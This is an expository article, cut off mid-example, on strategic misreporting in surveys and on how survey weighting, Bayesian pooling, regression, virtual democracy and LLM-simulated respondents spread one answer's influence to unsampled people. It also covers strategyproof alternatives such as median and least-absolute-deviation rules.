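# Strategic answers in surveys and feedback systems that infer other people's preferences

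## The problem and the terms it needs

Strategic answering means giving an untrue answer to a survey, poll or rating form to influence a decision based on the answers. Researchers have long studied it in the theory of elections, where nearly everyone affected by the result can vote. In surveys, most of the people affected never answer, and whoever runs the survey estimates their preferences from the answers of the few who do. An untrue answer can therefore also change the estimate of what other people want.

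A town of 1,000 people is considering building a park. The council asks 10 residents what the park would be worth to them in dollars, net of their share of the cost. Someone who would get $50 of enjoyment from it and pay $30 in extra tax should answer 20. Someone who would pay the same tax but never go there should answer −30. From these ten answers the council infers the other 990 values, adds up all 1,000 figures, and builds the park if the total is above zero.

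The ten people whose answers enter the data are the *respondents*. The other 990 are the *unsampled people*, whom nobody asked but whom the decision affects. The figure the council records for each unsampled person is an *imputed preference*, and the statistical rule that turns the ten answers into 990 figures is the *inference model*. A respondent's *stake* is what he or she gains or loses from the resulting decision. The resident who would never visit has a stake of $30 because he or she would lose that much if the council builds.

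The simplest inference model gives every unsampled person the average of the ten answers, so changing one answer changes the figures for 990 other people as well as the respondent's own. A better model might use what the council knows about each household, such as its distance from the site or whether it has children. Language models can also infer preferences. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) uses data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election, when volunteers chose between random pairs drawn from 67 policies of the two main candidates. After further training on these choices, six language models predicted unseen choices more accurately than a rule that assumes people on the left or right always back their own candidate's proposals. Using a model to fill out a random sample also gave a better estimate of the whole group's preferences than the sample alone.

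Those models were small or old (including GPT-3.5 Turbo), and newer ones may well do better. On the other side, Kennedy, of the polling organisation Pew Research Center, points to research in which AI-generated polls stereotyped demographic groups, had trouble with Republican viewpoints and understated how much people disagree, according to the news report *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026). All of this evidence concerns how well a model extends answers that people gave in good faith, not how it behaves when some respondents are trying to move the estimate.

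Whether respondents answer strategically depends on whether they care about the outcome and think their answers could affect it. In *Incentive and Information Properties of Preference Questions*, the economists Carson and Groves (2010) call a question consequential if respondents believe that their answers have at least some chance of influencing a decision they care about. If a question isn't consequential, every answer serves the respondent's interests equally well, so economic theory gives no basis for predicting what people will write. Carson and Groves think most surveys that put a value on public goods are consequential, because nobody would pay for a survey that the agency was clearly going to ignore. Believing that a question is consequential gives people a reason to take it seriously, but also a reason to distort their answers. Paul Samuelson warned in 1954 that if a government relied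 on questionnaires to learn what the public wanted, respondents would exploit them for their own gain.

### What a respondent may care about

A respondent may care about their own outcome, the group's decision, or what the system infers that other people want, and each of these concerns can give them a reason to lie in a different way.

The purest case of the personal result is a survey whose answers determine the price the respondent faces. *Strategic Responses to Personalized Pricing and Demand for Privacy* (2023) describes such an experiment. The researchers trained a pricing model on 804 responses, then told new participants that their survey answers would determine the price they faced for a lottery. About 300 people answered questions about their attitude to risk, and another 300 answered questions about films. The researchers expected participants to see how their attitude to risk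 related to the lottery's price, but not how their taste in films did. In general, respondents need some idea of how the inference model works before they can benefit from lying.

When the answers feed into a common decision, the direction of the lie depends on how they will be used. Zawojska and Krawczyk (2026), in *Choice-matching for incentive-compatible elicitation of stated preferences*, consider people who want a public good and are asked an open-ended question about the most they would pay for it. These people have a reason to overstate if they think the sum of the stated amounts decides whether the good gets built, and a reason to understate if they think the amounts will set their individual bills. In the town, the cost shares are fixed in advance, so residents who want the good only have a reason to overstate, and one who stands to gain $20 may as well write 2,000.

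The remaining concern is how a person's answer affects the values inferred for other people. This hardly arises in an election, where a ballot counts only for the person who cast it. Imagine a shopkeeper who is indifferent to the park but expects the council to reuse the 990 imputed values next year, when it decides whether to close the high street to cars. His answer about the park matters to him mainly because the council will treat it as evidence about his neighbours. Altruism can have a similar effect. Zawojska and Krawczyk mention recent work suggesting that people who believe their answers matter sometimes respond out of a sense of responsibility for others, for instance when the policy would put a compulsory tax on everyone. A resident to whom the park is worth $20 might answer −10 because she worries about the pensioners next door. The council will read −10 as her own value and then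 attribute something like it to the pensioners and everyone else.

### Untrue answers that are not strategic

To misreport strategically, a respondent must know the true answer, have some idea how the council will use their response, and give a different answer expecting a better result. Many false answers are not strategic. A resident who forgets to subtract the tax, for example, has made an error.

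Carelessness is better documented. Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan (2026), in *More than just noise*, define it as failing to read or adequately process the question, and put the usual rate at 8 to 12 percent of a research sample. In their own survey of 1,112 Turkish university students, one item told the reader to tick "Neutral", and 126 students (11.3 percent) ticked something else. The careless students' answers fitted a pattern of agreeing with statements whatever they said, so they don't quite cancel out as random answers might. The survey firm SSRS describes a similar tilt towards positive answers in online panels that anyone can join, where some people answer at random to collect the fee as fast as possible (SSRS's *How machine learning and a parallel probability sample can help* covers ways of catching them). These people respond to the fee and have no stake in the park.

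The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If the council changes how it combines the answers, a strategic respondent will reconsider what to write, but a careless one won't. Removing the benefit of lying also won't stop someone who wants to wreck the estimate and has nothing to gain from the park either way. Against that person, the council can only limit the damage that any one answer does. A rule that is safe against each respondent acting alone can still fail against a group that agrees on its answers beforehand.

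### The mean and the median

A rule is *strategyproof* if no respondent can gain by answering untruthfully, whatever the others answer. A rule fails this standard even if lying would help only in rare circumstances. Under a strategyproof rule, respondents don't need to guess what anyone else will say.

Suppose the town has decided to build, and five residents say how much it should spend, in tens of thousands of dollars: 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9. The mean and the median (the middle answer) are both 5. The resident who wants 6 can get it by lying. The other four answers add up to 19, so if she reports 11, the total is 30 and the mean is 6. The resident who wants 9 can get it in the same way by reporting 29. If both lie at once, each expecting the rest to be honest, the mean is 10, which is more than either of them wanted.

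She can't gain by misreporting if the result is the median. If she reports 11, the answers are 2, 3, 5, 9 and 11, and the median is still 5. The other four answers are 2, 3, 5 and 9, so if she reports a number between 3 and 5, that number becomes the median. If she reports a higher number, the median is 5, and if she reports a lower one, it is 3. She wants 6, and the closest she can get is 5, which she already gets by answering truthfully. The same reasoning works for each of the others, and for any odd number of respondents.

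Francis Galton argued for the median in 1907, though he was thinking more of eccentric judgments than of strategic ones. His examples, as the biography *Life and Letters of Francis Galton* recounts, were a jury setting damages and a committee setting a sum of money. He objected that the average gives "a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness", as quoted in the biography's chapter *Statistical Investigations*.

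The argument for the median requires preferences to be *single-peaked*, which means that the options lie along a line, each person has one favourite point on it, and each likes an option less the further it lies from that point. Preferences over budgets often meet this condition. But suppose the resident who wants 6 thinks a half-equipped park at 5 would be a waste and would prefer a cheap lawn at 3. Then she should report 3, which makes the answers 2, 3, 3, 5 and 9 and lowers the median from 5 to 3. The condition fails completely for things that people want far away from them. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) contrasts a school or a hospital, for which single peaks are plausible, with a prison, for which each person has a worst location and is happier the further the prison is from it. The council can't enforce the condition by throwing out answers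 that violate it, because, as Conitzer and Walsh point out in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, that only forces people to misreport.

In *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, Moulin (1980) studied rules that ask each person only for a favourite point. When preferences are single-peaked, the only such rules that are strategyproof, treat everyone alike and never pick a result when everyone prefers another are versions of the median. Some of these versions add a few fixed values to the reported points before taking the median.

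The median has two drawbacks. It is usually a noisier estimate than the mean when people are honest, and it ignores how strongly they feel. If six of the ten respondents would lose $10 each from the park and four would gain $40 each, the mean net value is +$10 and the median is −$10. A council that uses the median would reject the park even though it would raise social welfare, meaning the sum of everyone's net benefits. A council that uses the mean would approve the park if people answered truthfully, but using the mean gives all ten respondents a reason to misreport their values.

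### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a limit on rules that take everyone's ranking of the options and pick exactly one option without using chance. If at least three options can win and people may hold any ranking, then either the rule is a dictatorship, in which one fixed person always gets their first choice, or someone can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking.

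Conitzer and Walsh give a simple example. Three people vote among options *a*, *b* and *c*. The option with the most first places wins, and ties go to the earlier letter. One person votes for *a* and another for *b*. The third likes *c* best, then *b*, then *a*. If she votes honestly, there is a three-way tie and *a* wins, which is her worst outcome. She does better to vote for *b*, which then wins.

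Nisan's proof, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, uses an earlier result, Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. The theorem concerns methods for merging individual rankings of three or more options into one common ranking. If a method respects unanimous rankings and orders any two options using only how people rank those two, it must be a dictatorship. We can build a common ranking from a strategyproof rule for picking a winner by moving two options to the top of everyone's list, ranking the one the rule picks above the other, and repeating this for every pair. If the original rule lets every option win and has no dictator, this method meets Arrow's requirements without a dictator, which is impossible.

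Redesigning the questionnaire doesn't help, because the result follows from a broader theorem about procedures of any form, which Gibbard (1973) proved in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*. That theorem covers sliders, star ratings and points as well as ranked ballots. Adding chance helps only a little. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) extends the analysis to rules that involve a lottery. Every strategyproof rule is a random mixture of rules under which only one person's answer can affect the result and rules under which only two options can ever win. For example, the town could draw one resident's name from a hat and do as that resident wishes. Nobody would have a reason to lie, but the council would learn almost nothing about what the other 999 residents want.

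The theorem does not establish how often people get a chance to manipulate the result, or how hard that chance is to spot. Computer scientists have shown that for some voting rules, finding a successful lie is computationally hard in the worst case, and Conitzer and Walsh devote most of their chapter to this. This hardness gives little protection to surveys that average their answers, where the resident who wanted 6 could work out what to report with one subtraction.

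The theorem does not apply when there are only two options, and a plain majority vote between them is strategyproof. This is one reason specialists in valuing public goods recommend a single yes-or-no question. Carson and Groves cite an encouraging case from Rhode Island, where 48 percent of survey respondents backed a water supply measure at a price of $250, and 46 percent of voters backed it in the binding referendum that followed. But yes-or-no answers carry less information than open-ended ones. In a simulation that Zawojska and Krawczyk cite, 125 open-ended answers estimated the mean value as precisely as 200 yes-or-no answers.

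The town's original question faces this trade-off. The only outcomes are park or no park, so the council could count the respondents for and against. It asked for dollar amounts because it wanted to know how much people stood to gain or lose. But a strategyproof rule without payments can use only whether each answer is positive or negative. If answers of $20 and $2,000 ever led to different decisions, someone whose true value was one of them would sometimes do better to report the other.

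Payments change this, because they can make an exaggerated answer expensive. They also make the theorem inapplicable, because it requires every ranking of the outcomes to be possible. Once an outcome includes what each person pays, nobody ranks paying $20 for a park above paying $10 for the same park, so many rankings are ruled out. *Mechanisms with Payments* sets out the usual assumption that a person's benefit equals the value of the decision to that person, plus any money they receive or minus any money they pay. This puts everyone's gains and losses on a single scale, so a dollar counts the same for a rich resident as for a poor one.

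## How far one answer reaches into other people's imputed preferences

A respondent's *influence* is how much a change in their answer changes the values that the council records for the town's residents. Hold every other answer fixed and raise respondent *i*'s answer by a small amount. The influence of *i* on person *j* is then

(change in the value the council records for *j*) ÷ (change in *i*'s answer).

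The council records each respondent's answer as given, so a respondent has an influence of 1 on her own recorded preference and 0 on those of the other nine respondents. Her influence on the 990 unsampled people depends on the inference model. If the model assigns each of them the average of the ten answers, her influence is 1/10 per person. Raising her answer by $1 then adds $1 to her own recorded value and a total of $99 to the values imputed to the unsampled people.

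An answer's influence on the average is the same whatever people answer, but under other rules it can vary. If the council gave every unsampled person the median of an odd number of answers, only the respondent with the middle answer could change those assigned values by changing their answer slightly. A yes-or-no answer can't change slightly, so its influence is naturally measured by the difference between what the model infers from a yes and from a no.

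*Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (Giordano, Cima and colleagues, 2026) uses a closely related measure that puts different survey methods on one scale. The measure is the change in the estimated population average per unit change in one answer, multiplied by the number of respondents. A respondent with an equal share in the result has a weight of 1. In the town, a weight of 1 means an extra dollar in a respondent's answer adds $100 to the total, and a weight of 3 means it adds $300.

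### Survey weights

Pollsters give people unequal weights because samples rarely match the population. Suppose 300 of the town's 1,000 residents rent their homes, but only one of the ten respondents does. The council gives her a weight of 3 (30 percent of the town divided by 10 percent of the sample) and each of the nine owners a weight of 7/9. If she adds a dollar to her answer, the total now rises by $300, $1 for herself and $1 for each of the other 299 renters. If an owner adds a dollar, it rises by about $78. Weighting is therefore a form of imputation, even if nobody writes down a figure for each unsampled renter.

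During the 2016 US presidential election, one heavily weighted respondent shifted the results of a national tracking poll. The University of Southern California and the Los Angeles Times ran the poll with a fixed panel of about 3,000 people, and it generally had Donald Trump ahead when other polls favoured Hillary Clinton. In The New York Times' *How One 19-Year-Old Illinois Man Is Distorting National Polling Averages*, the journalist Nate Cohn traced part of the difference to one panelist, a young black man who supported Trump. Because the panel had few young black men, his weight reached 30 times the average and 300 times the smallest, according to the passage that Miller (2016) quotes in *Illinois African-American Republican teen blamed for huge national poll skew*. He alone was enough to put Trump in double digits among black voters, and he could improve Trump's national margin by one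 point. The published results covered only the previous seven days, and when he had gone more than a week without answering, Clinton took the lead for the first time in a month.

Someone with 30 times the average weight in a sample of 3,000 has 1 percent of the total weight. In a tied race, removing a Trump supporter with that weight lowers Trump's share by about half a point and raises Clinton's by the same amount, so the margin moves by one point. *Mister P can solve problems with survey weighting* (Gelman, 2016) reprints a reply from the poll's director, Arie Kapteyn, who said that excluding the man would move the estimate of the popular vote by less than one percent. The Los Angeles Times' own reply, *No, one 19-year-old Trump supporter probably isn’t distorting the polling averages* (2016), put the effect at "often less than a point" and mentioned a second young black panelist with a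 large weight, who backed Clinton.

None of these accounts suggests that the man from Illinois lied. He supported Trump and told the pollsters so. His case is therefore evidence that one answer can influence a poll's estimates, not that people answer strategically.

His weight was so large because the pollsters balanced the sample on very small categories. *The Dangers of Weighting Up a Sample* (Peng, 2016), again quoting Cohn, notes that one category was men aged 18 to 21, who make up about 3.3 percent of adult citizens. Kapteyn's team chose not to cap the weights because a cap could have left young people and African Americans underrepresented. The team also weighted people by how they said they had voted in 2012, though the Los Angeles Times conceded that some people falsely claim to have backed the winner. Because weights can depend on what respondents say about themselves, a false answer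 to a background question can change someone's influence on every other question in the survey.

### Prior beliefs and pooling

A council that already has some idea of what residents want will give the ten answers less weight. Green and Laffont (1977), in *On the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, worked out how much less. They assume that people's values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) whose mean the government doesn't know. Before the survey, its best guess at this mean is *m*, and the prior variance expresses how unsure it is of the guess. The sampling variance expresses how much individual residents differ from one another. Let *k* be the prior variance divided by the sampling variance. After *n* answers with an average of *w*, Bayes' rule gives every unsampled person the value

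(*m* + *nkw*) / (1 + *nk*).

An extra dollar in one respondent's answer raises *w* by 1/*n*, and so raises the value imputed to each unsampled person by *k*/(1 + *nk*) dollars. With ten respondents and *k* = 1, this is 1/11 of a dollar, or about 9 cents. Across 990 unsampled people, her extra dollar adds $90 in imputed value, plus the $1 in her own recorded value.

The prior in the formula is equivalent to 1/*k* imaginary respondents who all answered *m*. The more imaginary respondents there are, the less influence one real respondent has.

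| *k* | Imaginary respondents | Added to each unsampled person by an extra dollar | Added to all 990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 9.9 cents | $98.02 |
| 1 | 1 | 9.1 cents | $90.00 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5 cents | $49.50 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.9 cents | $9.00 |

The last row isn't far-fetched, since Green and Laffont used *k* = 0.01 in their own simulations.

Whether lower influence makes the decision harder to change depends on the council's prior guess. Suppose the ten answers add up to zero and the council's prior guess was that the average resident would lose $5. With *k* = 1, the total is −$450, and a respondent can bring it up to zero by adding $4.95 to her answer. With *k* = 0.01, the total is −$4,500 and each extra dollar adds only $10, so she would have to add $450. But if the prior guess is exactly zero, the total always has the same sign as the average answer, whatever *k* is. A strong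 prior then shrinks the imputed values without making the decision about the park harder to change. Even when everyone is honest, a strong prior makes the council slow to notice if its guess was wrong.

Pollsters can apply the same idea to groups within the population. Gelman's remedy for the 2016 poll was *multilevel regression and poststratification* (MRP). The analyst fits a model that predicts answers from characteristics such as sex, ethnicity, age and education, then averages the predictions, weighting each combination of these characteristics by its share of the population. According to *On the Use of Auxiliary Variables in Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2020), the method pulls a group's estimate towards the overall average if the group has few respondents, but leaves it close to the group's own average if it has many.

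Suppose the model gives the town's other 299 renters a value halfway between the one sampled renter's answer and the average of all ten answers. Each dollar she adds to her answer then adds 55 cents to each of their values, or about $164 in total, instead of $299 without pooling. If the model also moves the owners' values a tenth of the way towards the overall average, her dollar adds one cent to the value for each of the 691 unsampled owners, or about $7 in total. Pooling therefore reduces her influence on the values for other renters and gives her a little influence on those for owners.

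Giordano and colleagues compared standard weighting with MRP on a Twitter survey of 4,364 married women, 46 percent of whom had kept their surname. Standard weighting lowered the national estimate to 26 percent, and MRP lowered it to 29 percent. Under standard weighting, many women had weights above 30, enough for one woman's answer to move the national estimate by about 0.7 percentage points. The MRP weights were much closer to zero. Gelman expected MRP to have much the same effect for the man from Illinois, whose influence would "never be zero" but should have been smaller than it was. He also points out that MRP can't help if the people in a sample favour one candidate more than their demographics would predict.

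Nobody can determine these weights before the answers come in. Gelman's *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling* (2007) shows that in such models the weights depend on the answers, so the same person can have one weight for a question about health and another for a question about schools.

### Regression and leverage

Suppose the council predicts each resident's value from the distance between their home and the park, by fitting a straight line to the ten answers. Respondent *i* lives at distance *x*ᵢ, the average distance among respondents is *x̄*, and *S* is the sum of the squared differences between each respondent's distance and *x̄*. The influence of respondent *i* on an unsampled person at distance *x* is

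1/*n* + (*x* − *x̄*)(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)/*S*.

If the unsampled person lives at the same distance as the respondent, this becomes

*h*ᵢ = 1/*n* + (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)²/*S*,

which statisticians call the respondent's *leverage*. It measures how strongly an answer pulls the line towards itself at its own position. With several predictors, the leverages are the diagonal entries of the matrix *X*(*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ, where each row of *X* lists one respondent's characteristics.

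Leverage is highest for people who are unlike the other respondents. Suppose the ten respondents live 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 5, 5 and 12 hundred metres from the site. The average is 4 and *S* is 100. The four people at 5 each have a leverage of 0.11, and the person at 12 has 0.74. If she adds a dollar to her answer, the council adds 74 cents to the value of every unsampled person who lives as far out as she does, and subtracts 14 cents from everyone at distance 1, because raising one end of the line lowers the other. Giordano and colleagues found the same effect in the surname survey, where a substantial share of the MRP weights were negative. When a woman with a negative weight said she had kept her name, her answer lowered the estimate of how many women do.

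High leverage doesn't necessarily mean a large effect on the total. If the 990 unsampled people live at an average distance of 4, like the respondents, the gains and losses partly cancel, and her extra dollar adds $99 to their imputed values, exactly as much as any other respondent's would. If they live at an average distance of 6, her extra dollar adds about $257, while one from someone at distance 1 adds about $40. Like the renter, she has power over the total because she is one of the few respondents who resemble the people missing from the sample.

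A respondent's leverage also shrinks quickly when similar respondents join the survey. If five respondents live at the same distance, none can have a leverage above 1/5.

### Virtual democracy

*Virtual democracy* automates decisions by predicting how people would vote. Each person first judges some example cases, and a model learns that person's preferences from those judgments. When a new case comes up, software predicts everyone's vote and applies a voting rule to the predictions. Researchers have built trial systems for kidney exchanges, food donations and dilemmas facing self-driving cars, according to *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2024).

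If the software predicts each person's vote only from that person's own answers, nobody can affect anyone else's imputed preferences. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) uses this method to fill in for absent voters, based on what they approved in the past. But this approach requires enough answers from each person.

The Moral Machine is a website that asks visitors which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used more than 18 million of these comparisons from 1.3 million people, but a typical visitor judged only 13 cases. Chandak and colleagues considered this too few to model one person accurately, so they trained a model for each of 197 countries and treated each country as a single voter.

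When answers are pooled by country, a respondent no longer has a predicted vote of her own. Her 13 comparisons instead help determine her country's vote. She supplies a tenth of the data behind that vote if ten people from her country took part, but only one ten-thousandth if 10,000 did. Because every country has one vote, people in countries with few respondents have far more influence per answer, as the young man in the 2016 poll did.

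The largest share of a country's data that one visitor can supply depends on the smallest sample the researchers accept. Chandak and colleagues required just over 100 samples per country. If each sample is one comparison, a visitor's 13 answers could make up about an eighth of a country's data. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) also treats each country as a voter, but it excludes countries with fewer than 1,000 complete scenarios or a poorly fitting model, which leaves 137. With that minimum, one visitor's 13 answers make up at most 1.3 percent of a country's data.

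*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2018) takes a middle way between separate models and complete pooling. It gives each person their own moral weights but assumes that these cluster around a group norm, which the model learns from everyone's answers. The model was trained on each person's first eight judgments and tested on the other five, in groups of 4 to 128 respondents. Its predictions kept improving as the group grew. A version that treated each person separately didn't improve, because it made no use of other people's answers. The group norm that makes the predictions more accurate also lets one person's answers affect the preferences inferred for others.

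A respondent may change a model without changing any decisions. Chandak and colleagues also trained a single combined model on 100 samples from every country. It made the same choice as a plain vote among the country models in 84 percent of rounds, which suggests that it favoured the majority view despite the equal sample sizes. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) raises the same concern about averaging people's learned preferences.

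Public consultation platforms already use similar methods, since participants vote on one another's proposals but see only a few of them. Polis fills in each missing vote with the average of the votes cast on that proposal, as Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*. Remesh combines language models with patterns in people's past votes. The largest consultation in the paper's data, on the future of Europe, had 54,421 participants, 4,366 proposals and about 892,000 votes. That is less than 0.4 percent of all possible votes, so Polis's rule would fill in about 265 votes for every real one.

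Lequeu and colleagues tested several ways of filling in missing votes, and none reliably preserved the proposals' approval rates. For each proposal, they looked at the group of participants whose approval rate the method got most wrong. Even the best method was off by about 22 percentage points on average for these groups. A method's accuracy in predicting individual votes was a poor guide to how well it preserved the overall results.

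### Language models in place of respondents

Some companies go further and sell survey answers generated by a language model. YouGov and Kantar both offer them, according to *Aplaud* (2026). The way a company builds its system determines whose real answers the simulated ones are based on.

In the simplest version, an analyst describes a person to the model (for example, a 70-year-old widow who rents) and asks how she would answer. The answer comes from what the model learned in training, mostly from text by people who have never heard of the survey. If the council did this, its ten respondents would not affect the other 990 values.

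Other developers train the model further on real surveys, which gives influence to the people who answered them. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) describes one project that trained models on a repeated survey to fill gaps in the record of public attitudes. Another used country-level results from global surveys of cultural values, and its predictions improved even for countries not in the training data. Respondents in one country can therefore affect the opinions a model attributes to people in another. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026), which draws on the European Social Survey among other sources, warns that simulated answers may distort minority views and "must not replace human surveys in consequential decisions".

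In the Brazilian study by Gudiño-Rosero, the answers came from volunteers, who may differ from the voters they stand in for. *Aplaud* instead tries to predict a person's answers to new questions from what that person said earlier, which would give people more influence over their own predicted answers.

So far, simulated respondents have tended to match the description they are given more than the person it describes. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) tested two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. The models' answers were closer to what is typical for a given profile than the answers of real people with that profile were, and they barely tracked the individuals whose details the researchers had used. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that four models treat demographics as far more predictive of attitudes than they are, both in American data and across countries.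 If a model exaggerates how alike pensioners are, whatever it learned from some pensioners will carry too much weight in its answers for all the others.

In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025), Krsteski, Russo and colleagues found that estimates from simulated answers alone had a bias of 24 to 86 percent, and that correcting them against human answers reduced the bias to below 5 percent. When the number of human answers was fixed, using most of them for the correction worked better than using most of them to train the model.

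The simplest correction of this kind averages the differences between the respondents' real answers and the model's guesses for them, then adds that average to every simulated answer. This restores the respondents' influence. With ten respondents in the town, an extra dollar in one answer would raise the average difference by 10 cents, and the council would add those 10 cents to the simulated answer of each of the 990 people it never asked.

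## When misreporting to an estimator pays

A respondent with a lot of influence has a reason to lie only if some false answer leads to a result they prefer. Whether such an answer exists depends on the inference model and on what the respondent wants from it. Researchers usually test a model by assuming that respondents know exactly how it works and can calculate the effect of every answer. The results below also assume no payments, except for the results on adaptive questioning at the end.

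### Fitting a line to self-interested answers

The fashion chain Zara predicts each shop's weekly demand with a regression on past sales and the shop manager's requests. Managers' pay depends largely on their own shop's sales. The team that redesigned the system believed that managers often asked for more than they needed, especially when a popular item was running short. *Incentive compatible regression learning* (Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia, 2010) uses this case to introduce a general model of regression on data from people who care about the outcome.

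Each person in the model has an opinion about the right value at every point and cares about some points more than others. In the simplest version, each person gives one answer and cares only about the prediction at their own point. In the town, a resident's point is the distance from her home to the park, which the council already knows. She wants the council's fitted line to come as close as possible to her true value at that distance.

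Least squares, the usual method, picks the line with the smallest sum of squared gaps between answers and predictions. Respondents can gain by exaggerating under this method. In the earlier example of ten residents, the woman who lives 1,200 metres from the site has a leverage of 0.74. If the line fitted to honest answers passes $10 below her true value, she can add $13.51 to her answer and get exactly the prediction she wants. Someone 500 metres away with the same $10 gap has a leverage of only 0.11 and must add about $91 to close it. Dekel and colleagues prove that the same problem arises for any convex penalty whose slope rises without limit as the gap grows, provided the model can't fit every possible set of answers exactly.

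Least absolute deviations picks the line with the smallest sum of absolute gaps between it and the answers. If the council fits a single number instead of a line, this gives the median, whereas least squares gives the mean. Answers further from the line pull harder on it under least squares, but under least absolute deviations an answer $100 above the line pulls no harder than one $1 above it. A resident whose true value is above the line therefore gains nothing by exaggerating, and if she reports a value below the line, she pulls it away from her true value.

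To prove this, suppose a lie improved the liar's own prediction. Then her true and false answers lie on the same side of the honest line, and moving that line slightly towards the new one shrinks its gap to both answers by the same amount. If the move doesn't reduce the sum of gaps when she tells the truth, it doesn't reduce it when she lies either, so the council would have kept the honest line. The argument requires a fixed tie-breaking rule, because several lines can have the same sum. It also shows that if several people misreport and the line changes, at least one of them gets a worse prediction.

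Chen, Podimata and colleagues (2018), in *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions*, showed that in every strategyproof regression, the prediction at a respondent's point is the median of her own answer, a lower limit *ℓ* and an upper limit *h*. Once the other answers are in, she can't change either limit. If her true value lies between them, she gets it by telling the truth. If it lies above *h*, she gets *h*, and no answer will get her anything higher.

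The rule stays strategyproof if the council weights the absolute gaps or adds a convex penalty that pulls the line towards a prior guess. But the weights must depend only on public information such as distance, so the result doesn't cover the survey models Gelman described, where the weights depend on the answers.

The resistant line is another safe method. The council divides respondents into those who live near the site and those who live far away, and picks the line for which the median gap in each group is zero. Two economists claimed in 2004 that a wider family of median-based methods was strategyproof, but Chen and colleagues found counterexamples. In one, a respondent whose true value is 3 gets a prediction of 1 by telling the truth but can raise it to 1.8 by reporting 1.8.

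### What truthfulness costs in accuracy

A rule that ignores all the answers is strategyproof but useless. To measure how much accuracy a better rule loses, researchers add up the squared gaps between its predictions and the respondents' true values, then divide by the sum that least squares would achieve if everyone were honest. A ratio of 1 means the rule is as accurate as least squares with honest answers.

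The sum of squared gaps can be almost twice as large for the median as for the mean. Suppose 51 residents value the park at $0 and 50 value it at $100. The median is $0, and the squared gaps between it and the residents' values add up to 500,000. The mean is about $49.50, and its squared gaps add up to about 252,000.

Chen and colleagues proved that with four or more respondents, there are arrangements of points for which no strategyproof rule can guarantee a ratio below 2. For least absolute deviations, they proved only that the ratio is at most *n*, the number of respondents. For a survey of 1,000 people, the best ratio a strategyproof rule could guarantee might therefore have been anywhere between 2 and 1,000.

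Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression*, showed that the accuracy lost to strategyproofness depends on the complexity of the model, not on the number of respondents. Let *d* be the number of coefficients, including the intercept, so *d* is 1 for a single number and 2 for a straight line. Their rule multiplies each absolute gap by the square root of the respondent's leverage before adding the gaps up. The ratio of its squared error to the lowest possible squared error is at most *d* + 1. One part of the squared error is the same for every line and contributes at most 1 to the ratio. The weighted sum of gaps limits the other part, which contributes at most *d* because the leverages add up to *d*. No other deterministic strategyproof rule, or lottery over such rules, can guarantee a better worst-case ratio.

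Chance helps if lying only has to be unprofitable on average. To estimate a single number, the council can toss a coin and use the mean if it lands heads, or the answer of one randomly chosen respondent if it lands tails. Suppose one of ten respondents exaggerates by $10. If the coin lands heads, the mean moves at most $1 closer to her true value. If it lands tails, there is a one in ten chance that the council uses her own answer, which is now $10 off. Her expected gain and her expected loss are both 50 cents, so lying doesn't pay. For larger models, the council draws about *d*/2 respondents at random, forces the model to match their answers exactly, and uses whatever freedom is left to fit everyone by least squares. The ratio is then at most

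2 − 1/(⌈*d*/2⌉ + 1),

where ⌈*d*/2⌉ means *d*/2 rounded up. No rule of this kind can guarantee less.

| Model | *d* | Best ratio without chance | Best ratio with chance, if loss is proportional to error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number for everyone | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Straight line | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Ten characteristics and an intercept | 11 | 12 | 1.86 |

The last column applies only if an error twice as large bothers a respondent exactly twice as much. If her loss grows with the square of the error, she can gain by exaggerating despite the coin toss. Suppose the mean is $50 away from her true value and she exaggerates by $1. If the coin lands heads, her squared error falls by about 10. If the coin lands tails, her squared error rises by 1, but only in the one case in ten where the council draws her answer. With squared losses, the best possible guarantee goes back to *d* + 1. The council seldom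 knows how respondents feel about errors of different sizes, so the rule without chance is the safer choice. It works as long as each respondent prefers a closer prediction to a more distant one.

All these ratios describe worst cases and count only the errors at the respondents' own points, so they don't limit the errors in the 990 imputed values. There is some evidence that the choice of rule affects behaviour. Huang and colleagues cite a 2015 laboratory experiment in which people misreported more under least squares than under a resistant line.

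### Caring about other people's predictions

These guarantees apply when a council uses each prediction only for the person it describes, for example to set the size of each household's allotment. In the town, everyone's imputed values go into a single decision, and the guarantees can fail even in a small example.

Suppose the council asks only three people. Ann, Ben and Cara live 100, 200 and 300 metres from the site, and the other 997 residents live 200 metres away. The park is worth −$10 to Ann, −$4 to Ben and $5 to Cara. The council fits a line to the three answers by least absolute deviations. With these distances, the line passes through Ann's and Cara's answers whatever the three report, because moving it $1 closer to Ben's answer would move it at least $2 in total away from the other two.

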